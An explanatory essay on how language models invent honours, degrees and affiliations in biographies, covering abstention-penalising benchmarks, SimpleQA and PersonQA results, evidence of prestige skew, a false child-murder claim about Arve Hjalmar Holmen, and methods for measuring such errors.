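Chat training should teach models to abstain when they lack a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that it only partly succeeds because developers choose between models and training methods using tests that penalize abstention. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess's expected score on these tests is its probability of being right, while abstaining always scores zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance is worth making. The tenth test, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer containing a false statement.

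Taking points away for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*.

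If t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. With ordinary grading, the 60% guess would earn 0.6 points on average.

The rule works only if the model uses the right probability. In the earlier example of 100 professors, award A had a probability of 60% after the words "her honours include", but only 12% of the professors held it. With a threshold of 50%, a model that used the 60% figure would still name the award.

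Quiz questions may also discourage models from answering "none". SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, includes one about the years when a named politician was vice president, which presupposes that he held the post. A model tuned on questions like this gets no credit for replying that someone never held a post or won a prize, which is the correct answer for Marchbanks.

### How often do recent models abstain?

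Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to show how accuracy scores can discourage a method that reduces errors. They asked four models from the second half of 2025 each question. They then added a check in which the model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table gives percentages of all questions. The figures for wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

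| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about a third of the errors for Claude Opus 4.5 and two-thirds for the other models. All four also gave fewer correct answers with the check, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

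Three of the models rarely abstained on SimpleQA, even though they were often wrong. SimpleQA covers many kinds of fact, so these results do not show how often the models abstain or make mistakes on questions specifically about people or honours. The team used default settings and warns that this was not a controlled comparison between models.

The differences between models also suggest that grading is only part of the explanation and that developers' other training choices matter too. All four developers face much the same public tests, yet Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on almost none.

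Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. In their test, models abstained more as the penalty rose, and adding a check improved scores at every penalty. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the check scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They overestimated their chance of being right, which rewarding caution can't fully correct. Training models to abstain has a similar weakness, since Wang and colleagues found that it worked less well when strong patterns made a false answer look likely.

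The experiment changed the questions and the scoring but not the models. It shows that open rubrics would make a cautious method look better, but not whether developers who adopted them would produce more cautious models. The team also acknowledges that users rarely state how confident an answer should be. For example, someone who asks "Who is Ilse Marchbanks?" doesn't say how sure the model should be before it lists a fellowship.

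A biography also differs from a quiz because it contains many claims. In the theory, a biography with one false statement counts as an error, as does one with ten. If a biography made 20 claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being true, 46% of such biographies would count as errors. Kalai and colleagues note that it would be more natural to measure degrees of error. A model also loses less by abstaining in a biography than in a quiz, because it can leave out prizes and still give a useful answer.

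### PersonQA and what replaced it

The OpenAI test closest to this topic is PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. OpenAI has reported models' accuracy and hallucination rates on it, but the published totals don't separate honours and posts from other facts.

When a model abstains less, its accuracy and its number of wrong answers can both rise. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right and 15 wrong, while a second answers 90 and gets 60 right and 30 wrong. The second model has higher accuracy (60% instead of 45%) but makes twice as many false statements about people. The same happened on SimpleQA, where GPT-5 without the check gave more correct answers (49% instead of 42%) and about three times as many wrong ones.

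Anand, of the software company AIMon, compiled a table of results from OpenAI's 2025 system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In the table, o4-mini has an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%, while GPT-4.5 has an accuracy of 78% and a hallucination rate of 19%. If both are percentages of all questions, o4-mini abstained on about 16% and GPT-4.5 on about 3%. GPT-4.5 made far fewer errors despite abstaining less, presumably because it had learned more about the people in the test.

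Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026) repeats hallucination rates from a social media post (16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini) and presents them as a sign that newer models are getting worse. The comparison is misleading because o4-mini is a small model, not a replacement for o3. The article also leaves out accuracy, so readers can't tell how much of the rise from o1 to o3 came from answering more questions.

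The GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released in July 2026, have no PersonQA figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead reports results on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, made slightly fewer errors in these conversations than GPT-5.5 and was much less likely to repeat the flagged error. These results can't be compared with the 2025 figures, since the conversations cover many subjects and OpenAI chose them because they were likely to produce errors.

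In August 2025, OpenAI also published seven models' error rates on biographies, measured using FActScore without web browsing. The rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. The chart gives only the rate of false claims, so it doesn't show how often each model abstained.

A test built from errors that users flag will probably miss many invented honours, because readers seldom question an ordinary one. A model could do better on that test and still invent a fellowship for Marchbanks.

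## Do the errors make people look more distinguished than they are?

Zuckerman believes that ChatGPT's errors about people tend to make them look more distinguished. In Prospect, he attributes this "upgrade" to the text that models learn from. He argues that biographies on the web are mostly about accomplished people with prestigious degrees and several awards, so a model that writes a typical biography includes distinctions like these.

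The same reasoning explains errors that have nothing to do with rank. ChatGPT gave nearly all of Zuckerman's friends a spouse and two children, including friends who were single. He suggests that people who mention their families in a biography tend to be happy with them. Some biographies ended with the friend's untimely death, perhaps because many published biographies are obituaries.

Almost any invented prize makes a person look more distinguished, so a collection of invented prizes is weak evidence of a *prestige skew*. Errors show this skew if they make people look more distinguished than they are, and do so more than we would expect from chance or from the careers of comparable people. There is some indirect evidence of this for universities, but very little for honours.

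### Four possible causes

Zuckerman's own explanation is that distinguished people are written about more often, as in the earlier example where 20% of professors had an honour but 56% of the biographies mentioned one. Something similar may happen with institutions, since Li and Shi found that models recognised researchers at the most heavily covered institutions more often than equally cited researchers elsewhere.

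The promotional style of biographies could have the same effect even if everyone had exactly one biography. A staff page lists the grants a lecturer won but not the ones she was refused. Vague praise, which made up half of Bernoff's list of falsehoods, is also standard in biographies.

Reference letters are even more promotional. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) compared the invented parts of ChatGPT's letters with the full letters. The invented parts were significantly more positive and more formal for male candidates, and significantly less "agentic" (presenting someone as a leader or achiever) for female candidates. ChatGPT's inventions therefore exaggerated the tone of the letters in different ways for men and women. The study measured style and did not count false honours.

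A third possible cause is training on human approval, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes the effect of this training on false statements as debated. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it made models more truthful on several tests, while Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that it can reward answers that merely sound plausible. Someone rating a biography of Marchbanks would probably not know that the claim about the Leverhulme Prize was false, and might prefer that biography to a shorter one without the claim.

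Approval training can't be the whole explanation, because models without it also invented distinctions. GPT-3 gave Alan Turing a Nobel Prize, and the early Llama model gave a fictional graduate a degree with honours. Comparing the same model before and after approval training would show how much the training adds, but none of these studies did so for honours.

The last cause is that a person with no awards can't have fewer, so any error about their awards must add at least one. In the earlier example, a model that gave award A to all 100 professors would make 88 errors, 80 of them additions. At least those 80 errors (91%) would be flattering, even if award A were the least prestigious of the three and the model didn't favour prestigious awards.

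The result depends on whether omissions count as errors. A second model that never mentioned awards would make no false statements about them, but it would leave out the awards of the 20 professors who had won one. If omissions count, it would make 20 errors, all of which make people look less distinguished than they are.

Random substitutions can also make people look more or less distinguished. Suppose a country has 100 universities and a model replaces the true one with another at random. A graduate of the university ranked 70th would get a better one about 70% of the time, while a graduate of the top university could only get a worse one. A fair test therefore has to account for how prestigious each person's true affiliation is.

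### Are wrong answers more popular than the truth?

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, come closest to measuring the direction of errors on a large scale. They asked six models more than 26,000 questions in total about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They then compared the popularity of each wrong answer with that of the true answer, measuring popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions.

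Roughly 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the truth, depending on the type of question. The range for the other five models was 44% to 79%. The medians for GPT-3.5 moved in different directions:

| Question | Median popularity of the true answer | Median popularity of the wrong answer | Share of wrong answers that were distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film's director | 21 | 5 | 79% |
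| Song's performer | 31.5 | 39 | 82% |
| Player's birthplace | 75 | 186 | 13% |

If the wrong answers were random draws from the same pool as the true ones, about half would be more popular than the truth. Most of the results are close to that. Chance could also produce a figure above half, because GPT-3.5 tended to miss questions with less popular answers, and a random draw would be more popular than those answers more than half the time. For example, the median true birthplace had 75 language editions when the model was wrong and 132 when it was right.

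Birthplaces are the best evidence of a pull towards popular answers. The median more than doubled, and GPT-3.5 gave only about 1,150 different answers across its 8,667 errors. But more people are born in big cities, so a big city is also a sensible guess when the model has little information about a player. Cambridge is likewise a sensible guess for where a British historian earned a doctorate.

The fall for film directors is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 got 94% of these questions right, which left only 828 errors. In part of the study, Ni and colleagues gave a popularity of zero to any name they couldn't find in Wikidata. If they did so here too, invented directors would have lowered the median.

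Other wrong answers were strongly connected to the subject. In 20% to 40% of GPT-3.5's errors, the wrong answer appeared in more Wikipedia articles alongside the subject than the true answer did. A model might name a film's producer instead of its director, for example. Zuckerman's false Harvard degree is a similar error, since he had taught there.

These results apply only loosely to honours. None of the questions was about an honour, the models are several generations old, and popularity is different from prestige. London is better known than Hull, but being born there is no more distinguished. In the Sarita Adve example, the more familiar answer, a society that anyone in the field can join, was less prestigious than the alternative, a selective academy.

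Tests on newer models found no general bias towards famous people. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the names of two similar scientists and a description that fitted only one. One description fitted both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten except for the detail that the physicist had never received the Nobel Prize, which ruled out Einstein.

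The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61% of the 2,925 questions. If fame made no difference, the models should have chosen the more famous scientist in about 61% of their errors. They did so in 45% to 57%, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. The 61% baseline is more reliable than an assumed 50% because it comes from the questions themselves.

But every model failed the same ten questions at every reasoning setting, and these mostly concerned education, awards, professional roles and offices. In these questions, the wrong scientist had a well-known link to the thing described, and the right answer depended on someone not having it. The researchers suggest that the models relied on links between particular people and particular awards or institutions, rather than favouring famous names. Models may invent honours for a similar reason.

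### Elite degrees for invented employees

Prestige can be tested more directly with universities. Ranjan and Gupta (2024), in *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, had GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet invent 432 employees of Microsoft, Meta and Google, and their education. They then compared how often Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard appeared in these profiles and in the LinkedIn profiles of people in the same jobs.

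The four universities appeared 72 times per 100 invented employees, compared with 8.6 times per 100 real ones. GPT-3.5 reached 117 per 100, because it often gave one person several elite degrees. Gemini had the lowest figure, at 28.

The headline comparison exaggerates the gap. Most of the real employees were in entry-level jobs, where elite degrees are less common, whereas Ranjan and Gupta split the invented employees equally among three levels of seniority. The table compares real and invented employees at the same level, using the average of the three models.

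| Level | Elite universities per 100 real employees | Per 100 invented employees | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 7 | 66 | 9.5 |
| Middle | 17 | 67 | 4.0 |
| Senior | 23 | 85 | 3.7 |

If each level counts equally, the real figure rises to about 15 per 100, and the models overstated it by a factor of about five instead of more than eight. Every prompt also asked for a university, while some real employees may not list one. Even so, these problems seem too small to explain the whole gap.

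The models overstated most for software engineers and product managers in entry-level jobs. This could be because people seldom write about a junior engineer's education unless it is impressive. The models may therefore have learned much more about elite graduates in these jobs than about everyone else.

Berkeley appeared nearly three times as often as MIT on LinkedIn, but the models named MIT slightly more often than Berkeley, so they were not only exaggerating whatever was most common. This could reflect MIT's prestige or the amount of text that connects MIT with technology.

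This is the best available evidence for a prestige skew, because it compares the models' guesses with the careers of real peers. But the employees were fictional, so the models did not get any real person's education wrong. The result applies to real people only if models use the same patterns to fill gaps in their records, as extrapolation predicts. All three models are also more than two years old.

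*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models assessed people from more prestigious institutions significantly more favourably, while the apparent origin of a person's name made no measurable difference. This bias makes invented prestigious affiliations more consequential, though it isn't evidence that models invent them. If an employer used a model to screen applicants, a false Cambridge doctorate might help Marchbanks get an interview.

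### Why do models recommend so many Nobel laureates?

Some of the data on prestige come from studies that ask models to suggest experts. Barolo (2024), in *Auditing Open-Source LLM for Academic Author Search*, asked four open models to recommend physicists. Some requests were for leading physicists, and others specified a field, period, level of seniority or similarity to another scientist.

| Model | Nobel laureates among the physicists named |
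|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 35% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% |

Only 0.032% of the authors in Barolo's physics database were laureates. His summary gives a range of 22% to 35%, which leaves out the smallest Llama model. Gemma's figure is also less informative because the model declined most of the tasks. Laureates are reasonable answers when a user asks for the five leading physicists.

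Barolo measured how many of the people named had a Nobel Prize, whereas the upgrade hypothesis concerns how many people without a prize are falsely credited with one. A high share of laureates doesn't show that a model invents prizes, because a model could recommend only laureates and describe their awards correctly. Nor does a low share rule it out, since a model could recommend only obscure lecturers and credit every one of them with a medal they don't have.

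The audit does support one premise of Zuckerman's argument, that prizewinners are heavily overrepresented in what models have learned. Another result suggests that the volume of a person's work also matters. The physicists recommended by three of the models averaged about the 91st to 93rd percentile for total citations. After Barolo divided citations by number of papers and length of career, the averages for all four models fell to between the 52nd and 69th percentiles. The models seem to favour people with long, heavily cited careers, who have probably also left more text behind.

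Later audits are larger but examine much the same thing. *Who Gets Named* (2026) describes one of 22 models and another of 43, and notes that both look at whom a model names when a user wants an expert. Neither starts with a person and checks the honours that the model attributes to them.

### Errors that don't flatter

Real biographies also contain errors that make people look less distinguished. For example, ChatGPT left out Lin's Hoover fellowship and the doctorate of the American writer on word origins. A chatbot also left out an award won by the science fiction writer Cora Buhlert.

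Substitutions are the most useful cases, because a wrong university can be more or less prestigious than the true one. The table lists the clearest examples from the self-audits and the factual-question tests. The last column is a rough judgement based on general reputation.

| Person | True institution | False institution | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Bernoff (bachelor's) | Penn State | Harvard | Up |
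| Kalai (doctorate) | Carnegie Mellon | Harvard, MIT | Up in general fame, less clear in computer science |
| Writer on word origins (master's) | George Washington | Edinburgh | Depends on the ranking |
| Martin Monperrus (doctorate) | Rennes 1 | Lille, Bordeaux | Roughly level |
| Martin Monperrus (postdoctoral post) | TU Darmstadt | McGill, Inria, Gothenburg, Lille, Rennes | Mixed |
| Josef Kittler (doctorate) | Cambridge | Surrey | Down |

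Six cases are too few to establish a rate, and it is debatable whether each error makes the person look more or less distinguished. Carnegie Mellon is less famous than Harvard but has one of the strongest computer science departments in the world. Anyone measuring prestige skew has to choose a ranking first, and that choice could change the answer.

In the biographies of Monperrus, whether an error flattered him depended on the kind of error. Every false award did, but the false universities were of similar standing, and models that misdated his 2008 doctorate gave either 2007 or 2009. This pattern would be expected even without a bias towards prestige, since an added award can only flatter, while a wrong university or date can err in either direction. A general bias towards prestige should have affected the universities as well.

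Some invented facts harm a person far more than leaving out a prize does. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations: ChatGPT created a fake child murderer*, Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

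According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, ChatGPT wrote that Holmen had "gained attention due to a tragic event". It said the boys who died were 7 and 10, and Holmen said the age gap was roughly right. OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* says it is unclear how the story arose.

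The case counts against the idea that models simply flatter people, but it may fit Zuckerman's explanation. Professors get biographies because of their work and prizes, while a private person is more likely to appear in a news story about a crime or an accident. A model that writes about everyone as if they were notable might therefore invent a prize for Marchbanks and a tragedy for someone with no public career. On this view, the errors skew towards whatever usually gets that kind of person written about, and they look like flattery mainly for people in prestigious professions. The only evidence for this is a few anecdotes.

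Someone with no convictions can't have fewer, so any invented conviction makes them look worse. A study that counted only crimes would therefore find that all of a model's additions were damaging, just as a study of prizes would find that nearly all were flattering.

### Which errors do people report?

People tend to publish only funny or alarming answers, which also distorts the balance between flattering and unflattering errors in the available examples. Invented prizes make entertaining articles, like the one by Harrison Dupré, and false accusations lead to complaints, lawsuits and news coverage. Few people would write about a biography that replaces someone's university with a slightly less prestigious one or omits a fellowship.

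Suppose chatbots make 100 flattering errors, 100 mildly unflattering ones and 5 seriously damaging ones. If people publish 10 of the flattering errors, 2 of the mildly unflattering ones and all 5 damaging ones, readers will see five times as many flattering errors as mildly unflattering ones, although chatbots make equal numbers of both. Damaging errors will make up 29% of the published errors but only 2% of all errors.

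There is also a bias in the other direction. People who benefit from a false honour may not correct it or even see it, while someone falsely accused of a crime has a strong reason to act. It is hard to say which bias is larger, and the answer may differ between journalists, who write about their own biographies, and everyone else.

Self-audits that don't count omissions, such as Monperrus's, also miss understatement. To count omissions, a self-audit would have to start with a list of the person's true honours and affiliations.

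No published study appears to have ranked the false honours or institutions in real people's biographies against the true ones. *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (2024) comes close. It asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who had won the Nobel Prize in a given subject and year, and some of their answers gave the prize to real people who hadn't won it or to invented people. But the study sorted these false laureates by gender, and about 92% of GPT-3.5's and 85% of GPT-4's were men. It would also have been a poor test of whether errors make people look more distinguished, because hardly any prize is higher than the Nobel.

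Zuckerman is right that the honours models add usually make people look better, but arithmetic alone could explain that. The results for fictional technology employees are moderate evidence of a skew towards elite universities, at least in models from 2023 and 2024. A similar skew in real people's honours remains a plausible guess. Testing for it statistically would require comparing the errors with the true records of similar people. For example, if a third of British historians like Marchbanks had doctorates from Cambridge, a model that named Cambridge in two-thirds of its wrong answers would be showing a skew, but naming it in a third would not be evidence of one.

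## How can invented honours and affiliations be measured?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often language models invent honours for moderately known people, although existing methods could produce one. Researchers would ask a model for biographies of a few hundred such people, check every honour and affiliation against a reliable record, and count the errors. Honours suit this kind of study because many award bodies publish complete lists of winners.

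### Choosing the people

The sample should cover several bands of popularity to show whether errors peak in the middle. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* averaged page views over three years, which reduces the effect of a brief burst of news, and drew 90 subjects evenly from three bands. An even split gives each band enough people but makes famous people far more common in the sample than in real life. An average over the whole sample would therefore mean little, so the study should report each band separately.

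A sample drawn from Wikipedia would miss Marchbanks, who has no page. Researchers could instead draw names at random from university staff lists, journalists' unions and publishers' catalogues, then estimate how well known each person is from mentions in a large collection of web pages.

Every band also needs people with no honours. A sample of prizewinners would reveal wrong and missing prizes, but few cases of a model giving a prize to someone who has never won one. Each band needs people with several honours too, because a model can't omit an honour from the biography of someone who has none.

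A study probably needs at least about 100 people per band. Suppose a model invents an honour for 32 of 100 moderately known people and 20 of 100 unknown ones. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty.

The study should also include invented names, because any honour a model gives them is false and needs no checking. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains more than 60,000 names of nonexistent things, such as conferences and medical conditions, made by recombining parts of real names. It includes only names that never appeared, in any capitalisation, in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. It leaves out people, but researchers could pair real first names with real surnames and run the same search.

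An empty search result doesn't prove that nobody has the name. A model might read an invented name as a misspelling of a real one and describe that person. A low error rate on invented names may reflect general caution, since Jung and Gonen found that models which often abstained on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones.

### Asking for the biography

The wording of the question can change the error rate. When Jung and Gonen asked six small open models whether an invented thing existed, the models treated it as real 16.2% of the time. When the researchers asked what it meant, which assumes it exists, the rate was 33.4%. "Which prizes has Ilse Marchbanks won?" also assumes she has won some, so it would probably produce more false prizes than "Who is Ilse Marchbanks?" The second question is also closer to what people ask.

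Adding "the historian at the University of Hull" to the prompt would make the model less likely to confuse the person with a namesake, but it would also give the model more to extrapolate from. Asking with and without the description would show how much each problem contributes to the errors.

The length of the answer also affects the error rate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, 2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore test, changing only the number of words they requested. About 5.5% of the claims were false at 100 words, 7.8% at 200 and 9.5% at 500. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography would contain nearly nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one.

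Zhao and colleagues tested three possible reasons:

- **Early errors cause later ones.** They changed a detail in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. Accuracy after the first sentence was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the change. This counts against the suggestion by Min and colleagues that early errors lead to later ones, although a wrong nationality might do more damage than a wrong date.
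- **Long text confuses the model.** Accuracy on a person's career stayed at about 92.5% whether the model had already written 100 words on another topic or more than 400.
- **The model runs out of facts.** Accuracy was two to three percentage points higher when the model divided 400 words between two topics than when it wrote 400 words on each. Zhao and colleagues concluded that this was the main cause.

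These results cover all kinds of biographical claims, and Zhao and colleagues don't report honours separately. But a model would run out of facts about Marchbanks much sooner than about Harrison Ford, so length may matter more for people like her.

In Monperrus's test, which set no length, some models had far more opportunities to make errors than others. A study that compares models should therefore ask them all for the same length, perhaps 200 words. However, a model with only 80 words of reliable information may fill the rest with invented prizes. Running the test with and without a set length would show how models compare and what users normally see.

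Researchers should also ask each model for the same biography several times, in a new chat each time. With ten answers, they could distinguish a false prize that appears nine times from one that appears once. Ten biographies each of 100 people are still a sample of only 100 people, so researchers should average the results for each person before comparing bands. They should switch off web search and any memory of earlier chats, and record the exact version of the model.

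### Turning a biography into claims

The next step is to list every honour and affiliation in the answer. A useful entry gives the person, the type of honour or affiliation, the organisation, the role and any date. It also shows whether the model presented the claim as current, so that a former post doesn't count as an invention.

Splitting sentences can remove information that a checker needs. Zhao and colleagues give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film. "She won the medal in 2019" has the same problem, so each entry should name the person and the medal in full.

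The number of errors also depends on how finely researchers split the text. Counting each qualification once would avoid Bernoff's double counting of degree and university. Researchers should choose a counting rule before they see any answers, and two people should apply it independently to some of the biographies.

Some phrases need their own category. A checker would need the person's full record to show that "award-winning" is false. "Nominated for" and "shortlisted for" claim less than a win and are often harder to check.

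### Why winner lists are good evidence

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to interpret a missing database entry. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything missing from the database is false, while under the *open-world assumption* it may be true or false. The paper's sample record for Marie Curie includes her Nobel Prize in Physics but not her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A checker who used that record and made the closed-world assumption would mark the chemistry prize as invented.

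Wikipedia and Wikidata have many gaps, especially for moderately known people, so someone may have won a prize that neither source mentions. A complete list of a prize's winners justifies the closed-world assumption for that prize, so if Marchbanks isn't on the list, she didn't win.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2024) publishes a booklet with a complete list of its Fellows and the past recipients of many of its awards. The booklet also marks years without a winner, such as 2013 for the Allen Newell Award, so a biography that credits anyone with that year's award is wrong. Anyone can search the ERC's public dashboard of funded projects by researcher, for example to check the grant that three models falsely gave Monperrus.

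Lists can still mislead a careless checker:

- **The list may not cover the honour.** The ACM booklet lists Fellows but not Distinguished Scientists, the title that Grok 4 gave Monperrus. His absence from the booklet would say nothing about that title.
- **The list may be out of date.** The 2024 booklet covers awards for 2023, so it can't disprove a later one.
- **Names may match the wrong person.** The booklet has separate entries for Peter Chen and Peter P. Chen. A checker needs an employer or field as well as a name.
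- **The list may contain a mistake.** The booklet names Fernando Pérez as the winner of the 2018 Software System Award for Wireshark, a program created by Gerald Combs. Pérez was among the previous year's winners, for Project Jupyter, so this looks like a copying error.

Lists of nominees are rarely public. According to *Nomination*, a page on the Nobel Prize website, the names of nominees for the physics prize stay secret for 50 years. Anyone can quickly check a model's claim that a living physicist won the prize, but only people involved in the process can check a claim that she was nominated last year.

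Evidence from human CVs also suggests that honours can be easier to check than degrees. In *Identifying inaccuracies on emergency medicine residency applications*, Katz, Shockley and colleagues (2005) checked claims by American medical students applying for specialist training. Forty-seven applicants claimed membership of Alpha Omega Alpha, an honour society for medical students, and the researchers confirmed all 47 through the society's headquarters or letters from medical schools. Of 51 claims to an advanced degree, they confirmed 22, found 7 to be false and could not settle the other 22, partly because some universities' procedures prevented verification.

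An earlier study by Roellig and Katz found that five claims to Alpha Omega Alpha membership, or 35.7% of those it checked, were wrong. Three of the five came from osteopathic medical students, who may have used AOA to mean the American Osteopathic Association. Abbreviations in a model's biography could cause the same confusion.

The 22 unsettled degrees show why a checker needs three verdicts: true, false and unresolved. The share of false claims would be 14% if all 22 were real and 57% if none were. Leaving them out gives 24%, but that assumes they are false as often as the claims the researchers could check, so a study of invented honours should report the whole range.

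### Wikidata, CVs and the subject's own word

Many affiliations have no equivalent of a winner list, and neither do small local prizes. A checker then has to combine weaker sources.

| Source | If the claim appears there | If the claim is missing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete official list | Almost certainly true, if the person matches | Almost certainly false | Covers one honour or organisation |
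| Wikidata | Probably true | Unresolved | Large gaps for less famous people |
| CV or staff page | Probably true | Doubtful, especially for a major honour | May be selective, outdated or exaggerated |
| Subject's own word | Very probably true | Very probably false | Memory and self-interest |

Wikidata editors rarely add entries recording that a person or thing has none of something. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues, 2020) reports about 135,000 of these entries. Two properties accounted for 53% of them: "country", used mostly for geographical features in Antarctica, and a property used to show that a work was not a sequel. Wikidata is therefore unlikely to have an entry confirming that Marchbanks has no awards.

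Arnaout and colleagues suggest inferring what a person lacks by comparing them with similar people. If Wikidata lists a Nobel Prize for physicists comparable to Stephen Hawking but not for Hawking, they assume he never won one. This is reasonable for someone as well documented as Hawking, but for a lecturer with a three-line entry, a missing prize could easily be a gap in the data.

CVs are more detailed but not independent of the person they describe. Besides the false degrees, Katz and colleagues found errors in 41% of the journal articles that applicants claimed, although some were only typing errors or wrong page numbers. A false line on a CV could also end up in a model's training text, and a checker who relied on the same CV would then mark the model's claim as true.

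The person described in a biography can settle questions that no public record answers, such as whether a summer at Berkeley was a job or a visit. Researchers should collect each person's full list of honours and affiliations before showing them any biography, to limit the effects of memory and vanity. They can then check the major items against official lists.

Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, shows how useful a personal record can be and how much it leaves unresolved. She had used OpenAI models to draft a book of 366 short first-person entries about her own life. AI agents then compared the main scene in each entry with her memoirs, talks and other records. They excluded her ChatGPT conversations because those conversations had produced the scenes.

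| Verdict | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The record supports the scene | 12 | 3% |
| Real people or places, but an unsupported scene | 227 | 62% |
| Nothing in the record matches | 108 | 30% |
| The record contradicts the scene | 19 | 5% |

Renze reports that 96.7% of the scenes failed verification, but the record contradicted only 5.2%. The other unverified scenes could be inventions or real events that nobody wrote down. Almost any anecdote can be left unresolved in this way, whereas a complete list of winners would settle most claims about major prizes.

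The audit also shows the value of asking the subject. The agents had listed some details of Renze's education as a recurring falsehood, but she confirmed that they were true. Another recurring claim inflated her role at Evernote, a software company where she was the eighth employee. A list of former staff wouldn't expose that error, because she did work there and only the role is wrong.

Renze's results are weak evidence of how often models invent honours in ordinary biographies. Renze asked the models for personal stories and gave them only a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, so they had to make up most of the material.

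### Can another model do the checking?

A study of 300 people with ten biographies each would produce 3,000 texts, too many for most teams to read closely. Researchers often use a second model, called a *judge*, to find the false claims.

Monperrus tested five judges on the biographies he had already marked by hand. He scored them on *precision*, the share of the judge's flags that were correct, and *recall*, the share of known errors that it found. *F1* combines the two, and is high only when both are high:

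F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o mini missed two-thirds of the errors, and three-quarters of its flags were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro found most of the errors and almost never raised a false alarm.

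Monperrus gave each judge a list of all the false statements he had found across the models and asked which of them appeared in the text. This was easier than finding errors in a new biography, because the judges had to match wording rather than work out whether he had won a prize. As he points out, this method can't catch an error that isn't already on the list. It would suit repeated tests of the same person better than a first test of Marchbanks.

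Model judges are less reliable when they have to decide what is true. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) used gpt-5.6-luna to label claims in biographies, then had two people with web access label some of the same claims. On 109 claims from English biographies, the model agreed with the human labels 75.7% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. The sample came from only eight biographies, but the gap suggests that even a recent model judge makes more mistakes than a careful person.

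The evidence a judge receives makes a large difference to its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues compared three automatic methods with the majority verdict of three people on 786 biographical claims. FActScore, which used one Wikipedia page, agreed with the people 70% of the time. SAFE, which runs several Google searches per claim, reached 84%. Their own method, BAFE, starts with Wikipedia and runs a single Google search if the page doesn't support the claim. It reached 89% at about a seventh of SAFE's cost. None of these methods used lists of award winners, which would probably help in checking honours.

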